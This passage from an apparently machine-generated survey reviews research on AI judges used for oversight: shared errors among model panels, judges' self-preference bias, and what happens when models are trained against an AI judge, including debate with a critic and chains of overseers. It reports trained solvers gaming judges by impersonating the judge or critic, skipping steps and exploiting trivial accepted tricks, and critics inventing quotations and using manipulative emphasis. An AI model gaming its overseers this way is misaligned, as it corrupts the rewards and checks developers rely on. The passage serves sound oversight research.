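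A panel of critics has an easier task than a panel of voters, because one critic that spots a flaw can point it out to the judge, while one correct voter among nine is outvoted. The relevant measure for critics is how often all of them miss a flaw, and Chen's 5.2 per cent is closer to that than any average correlation is. Adding critics could therefore help more than adding judges, provided that the judge can recognise a good objection that only one critic raises.

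Developers could also choose panel members by how differently they behave, without relying on company names. Tieman and Markou estimate this by compressing the models' answers to open-ended prompts. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed lengths of two answers, and C(xy) is the compressed length of both together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Answers that take up 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together have a distance of (150 − 100) / 120, or 0.42. If they fit into 125 bytes together, they have more structure in common and the distance is only 0.21. Tieman and Markou then subtract the part of the distance that answer length and the mix of characters would explain. Measuring the distance requires no answer key. Among 38 models, pairs with a greater remaining distance gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the average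 correlation was a modest −0.22. Five-model panels chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than panels of similar ability, but most of the shared errors remained.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Nearly all of these measurements depend on knowing the right answers, which a developer won't have for the work that most needs oversight. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution. They take two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask two models about each statement separately. If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, so they share at least one error even if nobody knows which statement is false.

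Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test proves that they share at least 6 errors, but it can't detect the other 4. On three datasets, between 8 and 37 per cent of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and the test could prove only 2 to 11 per cent false.

The test misses cases in which the models are wrong but consistent. No analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one from two models that got the question right. For example, models that all apply the four-year rule for leap years would accept that 2100 is a leap year and reject the claim that it isn't, so their verdicts would contain no contradiction.

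## Do models favour their own work when they judge it?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above what the quality warrants because the output is its own. A judge that approves its own wrong answer may be showing this tendency, but it may also just be repeating the mistake that produced the answer.

How often a judge picks its own answer doesn't measure self-preference, because a strong model's answer is often the best one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4 per cent of competing answers, but the other seven judges also ranked Opus 5 best on average.

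### Separating bias from good judgment

On tasks with a ground truth, researchers can look only at the cases where the judge's own answer is wrong. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this for rubric-based grading, in which a judge decides whether an answer meets each item on a list of criteria. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems, and the criteria were 5,685 tests that the programs should pass. The researchers took the tests that a program really fails and calculated

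ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge marks as passes) / (average share for programs by unrelated models).

A judge that is equally lenient with its own programs and other models' has a ratio of 1. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, gpt-oss-120B about 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.8, while several other judges were close to 1. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it was the most accurate judge and made few mistakes about other models' programs. To take an invented example, if it wrongly passed 2 per cent of other models' failed programs, a ratio of 20 would mean that it wrongly passed 40 per cent of its own.

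GPT-5's bugs may also be harder to spot than a weaker model's. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs failed. The ratio was still between 5 and 12. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the bias was much smaller, and only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

A model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at grading it, and would then approve many wrong answers whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own. They then swapped in another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's:

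self-preference = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer).

On a general knowledge benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 62.0 per cent and for other models' inferior answers with an average probability of 42.7 per cent, so its self-preference was 19.3 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 32.9 per cent of the time, but voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so it had no self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments in this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and found only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference that the older method had measured.

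That average comes mostly from older and smaller models, and the larger ones tended to keep more of the bias. The correction also doesn't make the judges better. If Qwen2.5-72B votes for other models' wrong answers 43 per cent of the time, it will reward many errors in training even without favouring itself.

### When no answer key exists

For open-ended work, one option is to compare answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests. Two other models scored each answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each judge then compared its own answer with equally good ones, seeing each pair twice with the order swapped. Yang and colleagues took the rate at which the judge chose its own answer both times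 and subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer both times when other models had written the pair.

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, a bias of 30.7 percentage points towards itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 per cent, against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, a bias of 22.9 points against itself.

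The baseline does not seem to remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In any pair of outside answers, the judge rates one higher and the other lower, so averaging over both measures the judge's consistency and cancels out its preferences. A judge that rates long answers higher and also writes long answers would still appear to favour itself.

Ansari and colleagues instead kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The measure of bias is

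(average place from the seven other judges) − (place from the model's own judge).

The places in this table follow from the published biases and win rates, with 1 as the best place and 8 as the worst.

| Author of the answer | Average place, own judge | Average place, other judges | Bias in places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
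| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always ranked its own answers at or near the top, while the other judges ranked the same answers slightly below the middle. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

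A judge can appear to favour its own work in its rankings but not in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. It presumably marks all the models strictly. The method's main weakness is that it treats the other judges as the standard, and they could be wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not finished having doctors check the rankings.

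### Judges also favour their model family

A judge may also favour text by related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge rated text that it had written itself.

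The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this measure, Qwen favoured its family by 16.0 points and Yi slightly disfavoured its own. But the measure mostly reflects quality, because Qwen had the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge j gives to candidate family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c),

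where b(c) is how good the family's answers are in general and γ(j, c) is any extra support from this particular judge. Comparing different judges of the same family's answers removes b(c). Qwen's answers received 62.0 per cent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's received 49.7 and 42.1 per cent, which is also a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. It did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human ratings of the same answers, although the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of them.

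The pattern also appears in image captioning. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models that can read images score captions for 4,500 pictures. After the researchers adjusted for caption quality and each judge's strictness, all twelve favoured their own captions, and some also favoured captions by related models.

### Recognition, familiarity and labels

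The first well-known explanation was that judges recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models that were better at picking out their own news summaries also favoured them more. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with their control, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

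Pombal and colleagues found newer evidence for recognition. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each program. When a judge correctly claimed a program as its own, it was 1.88 times as likely to overlook a failure as it was for unrelated programs. For its own programs that it didn't recognise, the ratio was 0.72. This is a large difference, but a judge might claim a program because it had already judged the program to be good.

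Another explanation, proposed by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri in 2024, is that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, which is low when a model predicts the text well. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges gave low-perplexity text higher ratings than people did. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model because it generated the text by choosing likely tokens.

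Awuni and colleagues measured how familiar text from a judge's own model family was to it, using how well the judge could predict the text. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other text, which gives perplexities of about 2 and 4. Adding this difference to their statistical model reduced the estimated bias towards the judge's own family by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61 per cent of the bias, because a family's shared idea of a good answer could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated. Familiarity explains less of the bias on code. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the programs that each judge found most predictable, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook failures in their own programs as in others'.

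A judge may also respond to being told who wrote something. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated this from writing style by giving the judges no model-written text. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and then scored such selections from 1 to 7. The prompt described a selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and half of these labels were false. The average scores were:

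| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labelling work as the judge's "own" raised its score by about 0.43 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under this label. In a follow-up with research proposals, the same label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

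Labels can also lead a model to favour another's answer over its own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied discussions among copies of one model, with no separate judge. Each copy saw its own previous answer and another copy's, and could then revise its own. When the two answers differed, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other copy's answer more often than it kept its own, by 61 percentage points on one benchmark. Removing the labels that showed which answer was whose reduced the gap to 2 points. Most of the other models also deferred to their peers. One possible reason is that models treat disagreement in a discussion as a request to revise their answers, whereas a judge is asked only for a score.

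### Does hiding the author remove the bias?

Two of these studies seem to give opposite answers. Chae and colleagues also ran their experiment without labels. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, they found an average self-preference of 0.18 points, which fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave nearly every selection the same marks. Ansari and colleagues, however, found a large bias with names hidden. Showing the names reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions.

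The material probably explains why the judges did not favour their own selections. A judge may favour a medical answer because its style, structure and choice of evidence match what the judge would have written, but lists of ready-made sentences have none of these features. The selections still had recognisable patterns, because a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made each one about half the time. This fits the view that blind self-preference comes mainly from how a text is written.

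The method of judging may matter too. Ansari and colleagues had judges rank answers side by side, while Chae and colleagues showed judges one selection at a time. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when judges compared answers directly than when they marked each one separately.

Individual judges can also be biased even when the average bias is near zero. When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality being scored, which is about as large as the effect of the labels. Some judges favoured their own selections and others marked them down, much as Yang and colleagues found with everyday requests.

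The labels also differed. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, while a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the model knows that this is its name, and the medical prompt told each judge that it was an expert doctor. The experiment therefore shows that hiding names isn't enough to remove the bias, but it provides little evidence about how a direct "own" label would affect medical rankings.

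A judge's bias can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down on everyday requests, but it was 1.78 times as likely to overlook failures in its own programs. On medical conversations, that ratio was 0.93. A developer would have to measure self-preference on the task it cares about, since the bias could run in the opposite direction on another task.

### What this means for debate

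None of these experiments tested a debate with a separate judge, but a simple calculation suggests what would happen. Suppose a judge adds a bonus s to any speech that sounds like its own writing, and two debaters make speeches of quality q₁ and q₂. If both debaters are copies of the judge, both get the bonus, and the difference between them is

(q₁ + s) − (q₂ + s) = q₁ − q₂.

If both debaters are copies of the judge, the judge's preference for its own style favours neither side, as long as it raises the scores of both speeches equally. It might not do so if the judge finds one side's conclusion more familiar because it would have given that answer itself. In that case the problem is a shared error, which using copies does not remove. A prompt that described one of the speeches as the judge's own could also make the effect unequal.

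If only the first debater is a copy of the judge, the difference becomes q₁ − q₂ + s. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave answers from their own family 55.1 per cent of their support on average, where unbiased judges would have given 50. Developers who use debaters from different companies may reduce shared errors, but they give an advantage to whichever debater is closer to the judge. A judge unrelated to either debater would avoid this particular bias.

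The bonus also matters when a model grades its own answer alone. If the judge accepts work worth at least 6 out of 10 and adds half a point to its own, it will accept one of its own answers worth 5.6. A critic that is another copy of the judge might partly correct this, since the judge would find its objections equally familiar. If the reward depends only on comparing several answers by the same model, as in the AudioRSI method, the bonus again cancels out as long as it is the same for every answer. But a judge that gives a larger bonus to its own most natural mistakes will reward them over better answers.

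Using copies doesn't reduce a judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of cases. If a judge prefers one answer regardless of order but picks it only with probability p each time, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50 per cent. The Gemma judge changed its verdict 78.8 per cent of the time, so the order must have affected its choices. With finished answers, a developer can run both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. But in a debate the second speaker replies to the first, so reversing the order means holding a new debate.

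Other remedies have only partly reduced self-preference. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then go with the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5 per cent on average. Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 as judge with a majority vote of five models from different families, including GPT-5. The panel was still about four times as likely to overlook a failure in GPT-5's programs as in programs from unrelated models, down from 20 times when GPT-5 judged alone.

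## What happens when models are trained to win over an AI judge?

A judge that is wrong about one answer in a hundred looks reliable in a single test, but repeated training can lead a model to exploit that error in most of its answers. Suppose a model uses a trick in 1 per cent of its answers. The judge always accepts answers that use the trick and accepts other answers 60 per cent of the time. In each round, the developer trains the next version of the model to imitate the accepted answers. This multiplies the odds that an answer uses the trick by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. After ten rounds the odds are 165 times higher, and 63 per cent of answers use the trick.

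When models are trained to win over an AI judge, only the judge's systematic errors build up, so a judge that performs well on debates between untrained models may still be a poor source of reward.

### Which errors training finds

A model can only learn a trick that it happens to try. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore predict which trick a model will exploit first from its exposure, the number of undeserved rewards it should earn per training step:

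exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of them that use the trick, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it (its false-positive rate). Their judges compared a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer, and some accepted absurd responses. One accepted a single opening brace on 63 per cent of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61 per cent. With 256 answers per step, a model that wrote the brace 2 per cent of the time would collect 256 × 0.02 × 0.63, or about 3.2, undeserved rewards per step.

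The small Qwen model that Lyu and colleagues trained almost never used the study's 14 tricks by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses contained any of them, and it exploited none in 300 training steps. The researchers then planted the tricks in its fine-tuning data at different rates, and the model exploited a trick in 12 of 36 training runs. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one it had been most exposed to, but in only 6 was that also the trick the judge accepted most often.

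The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, because of how the training algorithm assigns credit. The algorithm samples eight answers to a problem and reinforces each one according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The weight is 0.54 when the judge accepts six of the eight answers and 2.47 when it accepts only one. If the model can rarely solve a problem, a trick may be the only answer the judge accepts, and training then reinforces it strongly. This is most likely to happen on difficult work, which is what oversight methods are meant for.

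The exploited errors can be much harder to notice than a stray brace. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school-level word problems, using frozen judges that saw no reference answers. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. The table shows four of the twelve combinations after 150 training steps, measured on new problems.

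| Model in training | Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

When Wang used the true answers as the reward, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then, so the judges didn't cause its failure to improve, though they probably caused its declines.

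Wang also examined whether the gap in ability between judge and model determines how fast the judge is fooled. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, but it was also the weaker judge. Across all twelve combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less thoroughly (a correlation of −0.69). One judge was smaller than the model in training and solved about as many problems, yet the narrow gap did not appear to make it easier to fool. These results suggest that a judge's own skill may matter more than its lead over the model it judges, but twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and the models are tiny by current standards.

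### Adding an opponent

An opponent could make tricks less effective by pointing them out. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this with debaters based on Llama 3 8B, which argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts and then not trained further. As the debaters trained, their win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training models to persuade the same judge without an opponent to rebut them brought no such gain.

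After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also carried over to another judge. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, who seem to have learned what worked on one judge. However, the debaters' replies to each other barely improved the judge's accuracy, which was 77 per cent after debates and 75 per cent after double consultancy, where there are no replies. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the experiment couldn't show whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

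Kenton and colleagues tested that in August 2026 with their Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and its frozen, weaker judge. In the baseline, the solver's reward r is the share of the judge's votes in its favour. In the debate version, the judge also reads a critique before voting, and the critic receives 1 − r. A third version rewards the solver for matching the true answer, which shows roughly how much the model could learn from a perfect judge.

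The researchers measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of right solutions it accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The measure is useful because it falls whether the solver or the critic is fooling the judge. In this invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are right:

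| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Solver fools the judge | 70 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Critic fools the judge | 20 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

MCC can also fall without any hacking, because the solver's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot as it improves. A falling MCC is much stronger evidence of hacking if the solver's reward is rising while its accuracy falls.

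Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions 30 per cent of the way through training. It also used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the impersonation didn't develop and the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver's accuracy reached a higher peak and then levelled off.

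| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The paper's claim that debate recovered 45 per cent of the performance gap comes from the unrounded figures:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The gain is only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it can't stop training at the best moment, but with debate, stopping late did little harm.

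The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, some with different word limits or prompts, and only one run used true answers. The paper gives a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but says this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Slower learning alone could delay the hacking, although both players seem to have stopped improving about 40 per cent of the way through training, and no collapse followed.

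When the researchers trained the model on a fifth of the problems, it started hacking the judge sooner. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. A trick learned on a few questions can therefore work on many others.

### A weaker judge and a longer debate

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver quickly hacked this judge. Adding a critique helped, and letting the solver rebut it helped more. With the rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. In early tests, a rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, probably because one critique had already kept its verdicts stable.

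This is the best evidence so far that more debate can make up for a weaker judge. But with the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver used its rebuttals to make accusations of its own, in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

The researchers also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training largely overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at a similar level to the normal runs, with or without a critic. With the weakened judge, this held even when they also instructed the critic to mislead the judge. However, a prompt is easy to train away, and a model that had acquired a goal of giving wrong answers through earlier training might be much harder to correct.

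### The critic learns to fool the judge too

These results depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words on each critique. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

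A word limit also restricts honest criticism. If a solution fails because of a subtle condition in its fourth step, the critic may need to restate the step, give a counterexample and explain why the final answer changes, which might not fit in 100 words. The critic also kept using manipulative tactics under the limits. It wrote in bold and capitals and told the judge that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

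The reward rule encourages this behaviour. Under the standard prompt, the critic was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. But if the judge accepts a correct solution with all eight votes, the critic gets 1 − 1 = 0, so it gains nothing by confirming one. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Elasky and colleagues used a rule that avoids this conflict by letting the critic win by agreeing, but they didn't train any models with it. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in early debate experiments, but this did no better than the baseline.

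They argue that the critic doesn't have to be honest, because only the solver's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest available case whether or not the client is guilty. Their argument is reasonable as long as false objections succeed less often against right answers than against wrong ones. If false objections succeed equally often against both, the solver gains nothing from being right.

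Another experiment suggests that the critic is better at assessing solutions than at leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to classify fixed solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the critic may have changed them too rarely. In either case, a more capable critic wouldn't necessarily produce better verdicts.

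### Why a similar experiment had a different outcome

In a similar experiment at about the same time, another team trained Qwen3-30B debaters on competition problems from the MATH benchmark, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, though less than when it was rewarded using the true answers. But the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it started rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

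The solver can improve even while the judge rejects most of its work, because training responds to differences in reward. If the judge accepts only 10 per cent of right solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones, a right solution is still five times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to problem difficulty. The Qwen model had already mastered most of MATH, and they think this is why the other team limited its responses to 768 tokens. That could explain why accuracy rose so readily, since the model may only have had to learn to shorten solutions it already knew. It is less clear why this would make the critic dishonest.

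The other team blamed its rules, under which the critic is always rewarded when the judge rejects a solution and always has the last word. Kenton and colleagues' basic debate has the same two rules, so they can't explain the difference on their own. The length of the critiques seems a better explanation. The Qwen critics could write roughly 500 words or more, several times the limit that kept the Gemini critic from dominating, and the Gemini critic also dominated when it had no limit. The models, judges and training methods differed as well, and the Qwen results come from a single run of each version. Repeating the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit would test whether critique length explains the difference.

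The Qwen team also tried a judge of equal capability, the same model the debaters started from. This judge marked solutions almost perfectly when training began, so all versions of the training reached similar accuracy. As training went on, the debaters learned to fool it too, and it rejected more correct solutions, though this happened more slowly.

### Does the critic need training as well?

Training two players against each other is expensive and unstable, so a fixed critic would be simpler. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training any models. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a smaller Qwen model scored every pair. Choosing the best of n solutions imitates some of the effect of training. If there are N solutions and the judge ranks one of them in place k, counting up from the worst, the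 probability of choosing it is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite solution has an 18 per cent chance of being chosen, up from 2 per cent without selection.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary, untrained critic prevented this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mostly by averaging out noise in the judge's score.

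Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic has to train alongside the solver, because a fixed critic did no better than no critic in their early tests. The difference may come from how much time the solver has to adapt. Choosing the best of ten solutions can't produce a trick that the model would never have tried, or spread a trick from one question to another. Training can do both, so a solver may eventually learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Neither result is firm, because the main Arcadia experiment used only 28 questions and debaters with their reasoning turned off, and Kenton and colleagues give few details of their tests with fixed critics.

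The more elaborate protocols may also be harder to train than the theory suggests. Prover-estimator debate, which is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find, assumes that both players can come close to their best strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it with rewards that matched the theory, and found that the theory's assumptions still did not hold.

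### Freezing or updating the judge

Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. In debate, the critic is supposed to prevent it. The judge's weights don't change, but the critic keeps adapting to the solver's latest tricks. However, nothing similar protects the judge from the critic, which may be why the critic had to be restrained with word limits.

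Updating the judge during training would make it harder to exploit, but it would need known answers to learn from, as Anthropic's judge did in 2023. For open-ended work, the labels would have to come from people or from the models the judge is supposed to check. A small set of labels can also make a judge seem more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on a small part of the data, but it agreed only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set.

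An update can make a judge easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a fine-tuned judge with the original model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9 per cent against 93.3. But it accepted a lone opening brace as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original. On hard problems, models in training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

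Fixing the judge's errors one at a time doesn't solve the problem either. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues simulated a repair with a rule that blocked one trick, and each time the model exploited another. In several other runs, the model later switched from its first trick to one the judge accepted more often. A test before training can therefore predict the first exploit, but later ones depend on how the model changes.

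Freezing the judge during a run and updating it between runs may be a sensible compromise. A fixed judge makes changes in the debaters easier to interpret, and developers can examine what the model has learned before they update the judge. They would then have to test the updated judge on fresh examples of the model's behaviour, since its accuracy on ordinary answers could be misleading. The model could still do a lot of hacking within a long run, while the judge is frozen.

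### From mathematics to tasks without answers

Kenton and colleagues never used the true answers to train the debaters, so the same method could in principle work where no true answers exist. But they did use those answers to measure accuracy, which is how they knew that the runs without word limits had failed. Without such answers, a developer working on research plans or policy advice could see that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but not whether it deserved to win. If both debaters misled the judge about equally often, the failure would be harder to notice.

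Mathematics also suits a limited judge because a false step usually contradicts something the judge can work out. In an argument about whether a research plan is promising, there may be no single step to check, and confident language may influence the judge more. Carro and colleagues used untrained debaters and found no consistent benefit for model judges on questions about science and technology.

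In one respect, though, the task in the mathematics experiment was harder than ordinary criticism. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. So even after the critic found a real mistake, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. For an essay or a plan, finding a serious flaw could be enough to justify a lower score.

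*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides some direct evidence about training on tasks without checkable answers, though it doesn't involve debate. It compared judges that reason before they score with judges that don't. Models trained with non-reasoning judges hacked them severely. Models trained with reasoning judges reached nearly the maximum reward, and a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, also gave them increasingly high scores. The improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and much faster after that.

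This could mean that the models' work got better, or that the models found a style that appeals to both judges. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge in the same way to evaluate debate training on open-ended tasks. The stronger judge would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge, but it would miss any error that the two share.

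## What happens to errors along a chain of overseers?

A developer could use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use the stronger model as the next overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight. The gap in capability at each step is small, but after enough steps the chain could reach systems far more capable than the first model. If a single step fails, the developer ends up trusting the wrong model, and the rest of the chain depends on it.

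The chain of overseers is still a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence about what happens to errors along the chain comes from mathematical models and small experiments.

### The odds that every step succeeds

Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game in which the overseer tries to catch the stronger model and the stronger model tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

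p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400)).

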